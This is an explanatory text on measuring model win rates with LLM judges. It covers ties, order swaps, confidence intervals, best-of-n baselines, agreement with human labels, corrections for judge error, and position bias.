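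A tie may mean that the answers are equally good, that the difference is too small for people to agree on, or that the judge has missed a real difference. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested for missed differences with 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. Both answers in a pair reached the same correct conclusion, but one left out or weakened a necessary step and had citations added to make it look well supported. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs.

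With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 always chose the complete answer. Zhao and colleagues then told it in increasingly strict terms to ignore citations and presentation. Under the strictest version, meant as a stress test, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time and called nearly everything else a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, a model that always gave the complete answer would have a win rate of 100% with the first prompt and about 51% with the last. Milder wording had a similar but smaller effect on other judges. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called ties on 28.5% of these comparisons when told to put correctness first.

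### One order or two

Judges sometimes pick an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. Showing the judge the same two answers again in the opposite order (an order swap) identifies the pairs on which its choice depends on position.

Suppose a judge compares a trained model with its SFT version on 200 questions, seeing each pair of answers in both orders, with no ties allowed. It picks the trained model both times on 90 questions and the SFT model both times on 50. On the other 60, it picks whichever answer comes first both times.

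| Rule | Calculation | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders, flips count as ties | (90 + 30) / 200 | 60% |
| Both orders, flips dropped | 90 / 140 | 64% |
| One order, trained model always first | (90 + 60) / 200 | 75% |
| One order, trained model always second | 90 / 200 | 45% |

The same answers and the same judge can thus make the trained model look far better than its opponent or slightly worse. Results from a single order are the least trustworthy because they include the judge's preference for a position. How much this matters depends on how often the judge changes its verdict when the answers swap positions, which a later section covers.

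Another remedy is to choose the order at random for each question, which takes half as many judgments as judging both orders. In this example it gives 60% on average, but the result would usually fall between about 56% and 64% because how the 60 flips split between the models varies by chance. That range doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Judging both orders removes the extra noise from the random order.

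Some studies still show the answers in one fixed order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), for example, always shows the comparison model's answer first. That is adequate for measuring how often a judge's verdict changes when the same comparison is repeated, which is the paper's purpose, but a win rate computed from a fixed order needs a check for position effects.

Counting flips as ties is the safer default. Dropping them measures only how often the trained model wins when the judge is consistent, and the result can rest on very few pairs. If the trained model won 6 pairs and lost 2, and the judge flipped on the other 192, the win rate would be 75% with flips dropped and 51% with flips counted as ties.

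When the judge can call ties, it may pick a winner with the answers in one order and call a tie with them in the other. *Pinned and Still Unstable* describes Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval as both counting a tie as half a win by convention. Averaging the two orders this way gives a model three quarters of a win for a win and a tie, and one quarter for a loss and a tie. Yorke instead classed these pairs as full wins or losses when counting the outcomes that changed on a rerun. Classing them as ties reduced the share that changed from 21.2% to 19.3%.

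These mixed results can be common. In one experiment with an "equal" option in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), only 8.9% to 29.2% of pairs had the same winner in both orders. The paper also points out that a judge that always answers "equal" is perfectly consistent across orders but never picks a winner, so a low flip rate means little without the share of pairs that produced a winner.

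### Why "win or tie" flatters

Some papers add ties to wins and report a "win or tie" rate. If a trained model wins 40% of comparisons, ties 27% and loses 33%, this rate is 67%, which looks like a two-to-one advantage. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 53.5%, and dropping ties gives about 55%.

Ties count for both models in a "win or tie" rate, so two equally good models that tied 27% of the time would each score 63.5%, not 50%. The trained model is only 3.5 points above that level. The opponent's rate is 60%, so both models appear to be well above half.

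Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use this measure to test a method that steers 8-billion-parameter models as they generate text, without retraining them. GPT-4 scored pairs of answers to 300 prompts, with each pair in random order. The method's average "win–tie" rate was above 66% against every baseline, but the main results do not separate wins from ties.

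The lowest of these rates was 59.3%. If a quarter of those comparisons were ties, the method won 34.3% and lost 40.7%, so it did worse than the baseline. If only 5% were ties, it won 54.3% and lost 40.7%. Readers need the share of ties to tell these cases apart. Subtracting half of that share from the "win or tie" rate gives the ordinary win rate, which counts a tie as half a win.

### Sampling error

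The test questions are a sample of those the researcher could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different win rate. For a win rate *p* on *n* questions, each either won or lost, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side. At 60%, this gives:

| Questions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 50% to 70% |
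| 200 | 3.5 points | 53% to 67% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 57% to 63% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions. The interval covers only one trained model, so it doesn't include variation between training seeds.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that this formula gives too wide an interval when some scores are fractions. In the worked example, 90 questions score 1, 60 score a half and 50 score 0. The standard error calculated from those scores is 2.9 points, which gives an interval of 54% to 66%.

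The two orders of one pair count as one observation because they involve the same question and answers, so their results should be averaged for each question before calculating the standard error. Treating the example as 400 independent judgments would give an interval of 55% to 65%, which is too narrow. The error would be worse if the judge never flipped, because the second order would then only repeat the first.

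The same applies when each model writes several answers to a question. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, resamples whole questions instead of individual answers when it estimates an interval. Extra answers reduce the noise from sampling answers, but not the variance from the choice of questions. In an example by Miller, in which question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

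Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove this noise. Doing so changes the model under test, and it can turn a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right. The remaining variation between questions then grows, and extra answers to each question can't reduce it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many questions a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The study needs 153 pairs that have a winner if the better model wins 60% of them, and 617 if it wins 55%. If 30% of pairs flip, as in the worked example, this requires about 220 and 880 questions, respectively. A test set of 200 questions is therefore adequate for detecting large improvements but likely to miss small ones.

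Comparing two trained models through a common opponent adds noise, because each win rate has its own error. Suppose two models score 60% and 55% against the same opponent on 200 questions. If the errors were independent, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Miller recommends subtracting the two scores question by question, which reduces the margin when both models tend to do badly on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 7 points, which is still too wide to show which model is better.

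### What a win rate measures in theory

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask how researchers can score a model from preference data without further assumptions. They set two requirements:

- When there is one question and each model has one fixed answer, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.
- The score must weight everything by how often it occurs. If a model gives one type of answer 30% of the time and another 70% of the time, its score must be 0.3 times the first type's score plus 0.7 times the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of questions and of the opponent's answers.

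They prove that only one family of scores satisfies both:

average of *h*(probability that the judge prefers the model's answer)

The average is over questions, the model's answers, and the opponent's answers. *h* can be any function that always increases. If *h* leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate.

Other common measures fail one of the requirements. For example, researchers sometimes check how often a model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer in stored pairs. This measure fails the second requirement because the model may almost never write either answer. Direct preference optimization has a related weakness, because its training loss on stored pairs can improve while the win rate falls. Zhang and Ranganath suggest this is why it can help to choose between saved versions of such a model by win rate instead of loss.

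The proof covers only preference data. An answer key is additional information, so the proof gives no reason to prefer a win rate over accuracy when a key exists. The "preference" is also that of the particular judge, which may be wrong.

Win rate is closely related to reward under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption behind reward models. It gives each answer a reward *r* and sets

probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

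The difference in reward then equals the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. Average reward minus the opponent's average reward is therefore another member of Zhang and Ranganath's family, with *h* as the log-odds. If the assumption holds and there is no KL penalty, the policy with the highest possible average reward also has the highest possible win rate against every opponent.

Two imperfect policies can still rank differently on average reward and win rate, because a win rate largely ignores margins. Suppose the opponent's answers all have a reward of 0. Policy A's answers all have a reward of 1, so it wins 73% of the time. Half of policy B's answers have a reward of 6 and half have −2. B has twice A's average reward but wins only 56% of the time, because each excellent answer counts as at most one win. Whether A or B is better depends on how much a bad answer harms the user. Arena-Hard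 partly accounts for margins by counting a strong preference as three wins, so its score is not simply the share of questions won.

The Bradley–Terry model also implies that preferences are consistent. If answer A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time. Real judges sometimes violate this by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *TrustJudge* (2025) reduces these cycles by combining the judge's probabilities for each verdict across both orders of the answers.

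Win rates between models can be circular even when every verdict is consistent. Suppose a judge ranks three models' answers to three questions:

| Question | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| 2 | Model B | Model C | Model A |
| 3 | Model C | Model A | Model B |

A beats B on two of the three questions, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. All three win rates are 67%. So even if the SFT version beat the original model, a model that beats the SFT version may still lose to the original, and the researcher has to compare those two directly.

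Training directly for win rate does not guarantee a high one. Zhang and Ranganath used PPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model with different versions of *h*, KL penalties and sources of preference. Win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. Training on the preferences of the judge that later measured the win rate did not reliably help. How far a run reduced its training loss predicted the win rate better than any of these choices, so Zhang and Ranganath recommend trying several seeds.

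### A yardstick from choosing the best of several answers

A win rate of 80% may make training seem to have changed the model more than it did, so it is useful to compare it with the win rate of a simple method that changes no parameters. In this method, the starting model writes *n* answers to a question, the judge picks the best one, and the judge then compares that answer with one more answer from the same model.

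*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method, known as best-of-*n*, wins at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. The *n* candidates and the answer they are compared with all come from the same model, so each is equally likely to be the best. The chosen candidate loses only when the comparison answer is the best, which happens once in *n* + 1 times.

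They also prove that the KL divergence from the starting model is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, where log is the natural logarithm. Earlier papers had treated this upper limit as the exact value.

| Answers to choose from | Highest win rate against one answer | Highest KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 89% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |

Real values come close to these limits when the model rarely writes the same answer twice and the judge rarely scores two answers equally, as with long free-form answers. They fall well short when answers repeat. Suppose a model answers a factual question correctly half the time, with one fixed wording for its right answers and another for its wrong ones. Best-of-4 then wins 72% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Best-of-*n* cannot win more than 75% of the time, however large *n* is, because it can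 only tie when the single answer is right, which happens half the time.

A high win rate can therefore come from a small change in the policy. Best-of-4 makes no answer more than four times as probable, yet it can win 80% of comparisons. Extended to fractional *n*, the same formulas give *n* = 1.5 and a KL divergence of only 0.07 nats for a win rate of 60%. Supervised fine-tuning can produce a similar effect. By a formula from Zhang and Ranganath, a model that learned to perfectly imitate the preferred answer from each pair of its own answers would win up to 67% of the time, the same as best-of-2.

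These formulas depend only on the order in which the judge ranks the answers, not on the size of the improvement. If four answers are almost equally good, the best of them still wins 80% of the time as long as the judge can detect the differences. The ranking also need not reflect quality. Beirami and colleagues apply their KL formulas to a reward that simply favours shorter answers, and a judge with that preference would give the shortest of four answers the same 80% win rate.

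Researchers can use best-of-*n* as a baseline. They sample *n* answers from the starting model, keep the one with the highest training reward, and have the usual judge compare it with the trained model's answer. If the trained model does no better than best-of-4, the main benefit of training is not having to generate four answers each time, which may still be worthwhile. In Beirami and colleagues' examples, best-of-*n* has almost the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence from the starting model. A trained policy that wins 80% of comparisons at 5 nats has therefore moved much further from the starting model than that win rate required, and only other tests can show what else has changed.

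## Checking the judge against people and known answers

A judge that simply picks the shorter answer can still produce a high win rate, so a researcher has to check some of its verdicts against evidence from another source.

### What the verdicts should match

A judge can match the choices of typical users or experts, or it can match the facts, and these may differ. Suppose one answer to a tax question is friendly and clear but uses last year's rate, while another is dry but correct. Many users would prefer the friendly answer because they wouldn't notice the error, but an accountant would pick the dry one. So a judge that nearly always agrees with users could still be poor at checking facts.

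The best-known agreement figure comes from Zheng and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. They used 3,000 expert votes on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models.

Researchers still rely on this result. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (November 2026), a study of question answering over meeting records, cites it as evidence that model judges are a "reasonably reliable stand-in for human evaluation". But the result concerns a judge that newer models have long overtaken, and it is little evidence of how well models judge specialised facts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that a model's grading of a Polish legal exam differed substantially from that of expert examiners.

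### Agreement corrected for chance

Suppose people prefer the trained model's answer on 90 of 100 pairs. A judge that always names the trained model, without reading anything, agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them to pairs at random. In this example it is 90%, so kappa is 0. With two equally common outcomes, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

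### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine developers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences, including ties.
- JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs with labels for correctness, in areas such as mathematics and coding.
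- RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer.

The table shows seven of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 | 0.77 |
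| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 81% | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.45 | 67% | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 65% | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80% | 0.39 | 66% | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Across all 21 judges, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench and from 0.62 to 0.90 on RewardBench. MT-Bench barely separates the judges. GPT-4o is within 2 points of Claude Opus 4.6 there, but 29 points behind on JudgeBench, where guessing would be right half the time. One likely reason for the small differences on MT-Bench is that people agree with each other only a little over 80% of the time there, so no judge can agree with them much more often than that.

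A researcher who checked judges only against preferences could choose a poor one. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks. Norman and colleagues suppressed built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so these models may judge better when they can reason first.

### Why 85% agreement came with a kappa of 0.51

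Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates the judges' ability on MT-Bench by 34 to 41 percentage points because it includes agreement by chance. But chance explains less than half of the top judge's 34-point gap. With two equally common outcomes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, which is only 15 points lower.

The rest probably comes from ties. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to cover every pair and count a tie as a third verdict. Suppose people prefer answer A on 100 pairs, prefer answer B on 100 and call a tie on 100. A judge picks the same winner as people on 170 of the 200 untied pairs, or 85%, but calls a tie on only 32 of the 100 tied pairs. It agrees with people on 202 of the 300 pairs, or 67%. Chance agreement is one third, so kappa is 0.51. The 85% and 0.51 match the top judge's figures, although its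 errors may have been split differently.

Norman and colleagues' own explanation does not account for this result. They also put chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa of 0.78 if the judge had agreed with people on 85% of all pairs. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the two-outcome formula predicts a kappa of 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, close to the reported 0.88.

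The low kappa on MT-Bench therefore mostly reflects disagreement about which pairs are ties. It doesn't mean that the judges pick the wrong winner more often than 85% agreement suggests. When a judge picks winners in pairs that people call ties, those picks pull the win rate towards 50% if they split evenly between the models, and bias it if they favour one model. Researchers should report agreement on pairs with a human winner separately from agreement on ties.

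### Repeating a verdict and swapping the answers

Norman and colleagues also had judges repeat the same comparisons three to five times, and counted how often the verdict flipped when the order of the answers was swapped. Repeat agreement in the table is corrected for chance and equals 1 when a judge gives the same verdict every time it repeats a comparison.

| Judge | Repeat agreement, MT-Bench | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench |
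|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.99 | 19% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 12% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.96 | 13% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.95 | 8% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 11% | 11% |

Qwen 3 8B gave the same verdict on repeated runs more reliably than any other judge, but it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Running a judge several times with the answers in the same order can't reveal this inconsistency.

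The study measures position bias as how far the first slot's share of verdicts, counted over both orders, is from 50%. The bias was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's figure is hard to reconcile with its flip rate of 19%. Without ties, the share would be at most about 9.5 points from 50%, even if every flip favoured the same slot. Ties may have inflated the figure, since they also lower the first slot's share. The flip rates are easier to interpret.

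For length, Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They warn that this comes from one prompt and does not show that judges have stopped favouring long answers. It also mixes length with quality, so it can't show how a judge would treat a padded version of the same answer. (The next section covers the causes of these biases and the remedies.)

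### When the judge does not know the answer

A larger judge can still fail on question answering, because to choose between two factual answers it has to know the right one or work it out. If a small model has learned a narrow subject well, it may be right where the judge is wrong, and the judge may then prefer the worse answer.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, such as how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. Each question, with its answer, took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the answers right or wrong.

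The researchers then formed 604 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Judges compared the two answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The judges worked without a reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with one from an expert. The table gives kappa between judge and experts, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and those it had not.

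| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Judge's own reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
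| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Each row covers the same pairs, so the gain from left to right comes from the reference, even though the questions a judge got wrong may also have been harder to grade for other reasons. On questions GPT-4o could not answer, an expert's reference raised its kappa from 0.30 to 0.83, while a reference it had written itself lowered kappa to 0.16. Having the judge write its own reference therefore helps mainly on questions it can already answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on the same set of answers, a small judge with expert references could do better than GPT-4o without them.

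A wrong reference can be worse than none. For the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers compared several kinds of reference across all five judges they tested:

| Reference | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, which experts had marked correct | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| An expert's answer with errors added | 0.21 |

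The difference between the top two rows is within the margin of error. This suggests that experts may not have to write every reference themselves, though they do need to check those a model has written.

In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments on mathematics questions. This fell to 6 when it first reasoned step by step, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer. But Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers stored for mathematics and reasoning, which GPT-4 had written, and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

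References help less when quality depends on more than a correct answer. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges against experts' judgments on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. When the task was to decide whether a long piece of reasoning reached the right answer, a reference raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 60% to 89% and GPT-5.2's from 71% to 82%.

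References lowered GLM-5.1's accuracy at ranking scientific surveys by content from 75% to 62%, and GPT-5.2's from 33% to 23%. On pairs of creative texts, which had no references, GPT-5.2 matched 53% of the human preferences. Small models trained to write short factual answers are easier to judge, but a judge that works well on those answers needs a separate check before it compares research reports.

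### What high agreement can hide

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge's marking of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with marking by people who had the official answers and the relevant documents:

| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. But it put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, while people put it at 72.0%. In nearly all its errors, the judge rejected a correct answer, often because the answer wasn't specific enough.

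*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge agrees with people on a share *r* of cases, its average score can be too high or too low by up to 1 − *r*. With 85% agreement, a reported win rate of 60% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 45% to 75%, so the agreement rate alone can't show that the trained model is better.

Kappa doesn't solve this either. Suppose the trained model and its opponent are equally good, so each truly wins half the pairs. One judge is right on 85% of the pairs the trained model wins and 65% of those it loses, while another is right on 75% of both. Both judges agree with people 75% of the time and have a kappa of 0.5, but the first reports a win rate of 60% for the trained model and the second reports 50%.

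A judge that is worse than the models it grades can even reverse their order. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, while model A answers 90 correctly and model B answers 85, both including the judge's 80. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 90 and B scores 95, because B shares more of the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues produced this reversal on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with GPT-4's answers as the key and artificially improved versions of another model. A full reversal is less likely with small models because they are usually weaker than their judges, but it is still possible in a subject the small model has learned especially well.

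### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often the judge errs in each direction, they can correct the win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Let

- *q*₁ be the judge's accuracy on pairs the trained model truly wins, and
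- *q*₀ be its accuracy on pairs the trained model truly loses.

The judge reports a win either when it recognises a true win or when it mistakes a loss for a win. So

observed rate = true rate × *q*₁ + (1 − true rate) × (1 − *q*₀)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In the opening example, the trained model won 60% of 200 comparisons. If *q*₁ is 0.85 and *q*₀ is 0.65, as for the lopsided judge above, the true rate is

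(0.60 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.65 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.50 = 50%

so training brought no improvement. If both accuracies are 0.8, the true rate is

(0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.60 = 67%

and the judge has understated the improvement. Equal error rates in both directions pull a win rate towards 50%, while unequal ones can create an advantage or hide one.

To estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀, people label a sample of pairs that the judge has also compared. They should label each pair before seeing the judge's verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually accepted it, even when it was wrong. Labels collected that way would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

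### How many human labels this takes

The correction divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, so it also magnifies the uncertainty. When both accuracies are 0.8, it divides by 0.6 and makes the original margin of error two thirds larger. The uncertainty in *q*₁ and *q*₀ comes on top. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

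where *p* is the observed rate, *θ* the corrected rate and *n* the number of test questions. People have labelled *m*₁ true wins and *m*₀ true losses. The table applies this to an observed 60% and a judge with both accuracies at 0.8, assuming that two thirds of the labelled pairs are true wins.

| Test questions | Human labels | 95% interval for the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 49% to 84% |
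| 200 | 200 | 52% to 81% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 56% to 77% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 60% to 73% |

Without the correction, 200 questions gave an interval of 53% to 67%. That interval was narrower because it ignored the judge's errors.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. That interval is unusually short because the corrected rate is exactly 0 and an interval can't extend below 0. For the judge in the table, an interval 10 points wide would take about 680 labels, even with unlimited test questions.

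Human labels alone would then be better, since about 340 of them would give the same precision. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate in both directions must be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving one model was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction helps depends on the questions as well as the judge.

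Another correction, prediction-powered inference, needs fewer labels:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all pairs + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled pairs)

Suppose the judge gives the trained model a 60% win rate on 1,000 pairs. On 200 labelled pairs, people pick the trained model 66% of the time and the judge picks it 61%. The corrected win rate is 60 + (66 − 61) = 65%. A refined version of this correction gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they match people's choices poorly. For the judge in the table, it would need about 230 labels instead of 340.

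Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased correction can do better than this version under standard conditions. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed. With GPT-4 as judge, the saving was below half for all six models on MT-Bench. On MMLU, the saving was larger only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, which is closer to the usual case of a small policy and a large judge.

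If people label a random sample of the test pairs, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Lee and colleagues' formula. If the labelled pairs have a different share of true wins than the test pairs, it can be wrong. Suppose two models are equal, the judge is right 80% of the time in both directions, and people prefer the trained model on 75% of the labelled pairs. The judge would pick the trained model in 50% of the test pairs and 65% of the labelled ones, so prediction-powered inference would give a win rate of 50 + (75 − 65) = 60%. Lee and colleagues' formula would still give 50%.

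### When the correction fails

Lee and colleagues' formula assumes that *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the same on the test pairs as on the labelled ones. This is doubtful if the labels are for other models' answers. Suppose a researcher measures both accuracies as 0.8 on pairs from an earlier experiment, but the newly trained model writes in a style the judge favours, so *q*₁ rises to 0.85 and *q*₀ falls to 0.65. If the new model is no better than its opponent, the judge picks it in 60% of pairs, and the correction turns this into 67%, which is further from the true 50%. People therefore need to label the new model's own answers, paired with answers from the same opponent.

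The judge's accuracy can also vary within one test set, for example between short and long answers. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating *q*₁ and *q*₀ separately for each such group and then combining the corrected rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lets the judge's error rates differ across kinds of output. Each group needs its own labels, so the number of labels required can grow quickly.

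With a weak judge, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 is close to 0, so small errors in the estimates change the corrected rate a lot. If both accuracies are 0.55, raising the observed rate from 50% to 52% raises the corrected rate from 50% to 70%. The formula can also give a rate below 0% or above 100%. Lee and colleagues set such results to 0% or 100%, but an impossible result may also mean that the accuracies don't apply to these pairs.

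Allowing ties raises the number of independent error rates in the method from two to six, because researchers have to estimate how often the judge gives each verdict (win, loss or tie) for each true outcome. If people rarely call ties, the estimates for tied pairs are based on few labels. If people often disagree about the winner, researchers have to decide whose choice counts as the true outcome before they can estimate the error rates.

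Correcting a good judge's verdicts with too few labels can also make its results worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena and repeated the analysis with 100 random divisions of the data. GPT-4.1's uncorrected verdicts reproduced the human ranking exactly in 86% of the divisions, but a correction based on labels for 10% of the pairs lowered this to 46%. With labels for 40% of the pairs, the correction raised the share from 61% to 75%. Gemini-3-Flash's uncorrected verdicts never reproduced the ranking, and a correction based on labels for 10% of the pairs raised its share to 37%.

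## Biases of the judge and how to correct for them

When a judge's errors favour one model, it is often because the judge responds to something other than quality, such as an answer's position, length or style. How much this distorts the win rate depends on how the two models differ. A bias towards long answers hardly affects a comparison between models whose answers are equally long. But reinforcement learning often changes length and style, so a bias that cancelled out before training may not cancel out afterwards.

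### The order of the answers

Recent measurements of order bias seem to contradict each other. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges compared model-written summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The researchers had made the summaries almost equally long. When the judges had to pick a winner, they changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs after the summaries were swapped. The table shows how often each judge picked the same position in both orders, by the article's place in the prompt.

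| Judge | Article first: always the first summary | Article first: always the second | Article last: always the first summary | Article last: always the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Most of these judges therefore have no fixed preference for the first or the last answer. A researcher who moves a source document within the judge's prompt may reverse the bias without noticing.

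Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found very little order bias in five judges from 2026. They used 439 questions, each with one answer that a public dataset marks as preferred and one it marks as rejected. They also sent every prompt twice in the same order, because some verdicts change by chance.

| Judge | Changed after a swap | Changed after a plain repeat | Difference, in points |
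|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 5% | 21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 |

The summary study counts all flips, including those that a repeat would also produce, so its figures should be compared with the first column. Even by that measure, the 2026 judges changed only 4% to 15% of their verdicts. Neither experiment allowed ties, so forced choice does not explain the difference.

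The choice of judge explains part of it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o flipped far more often than the newer models on the same questions, and all four judges in the summary study date from 2024 or 2025.

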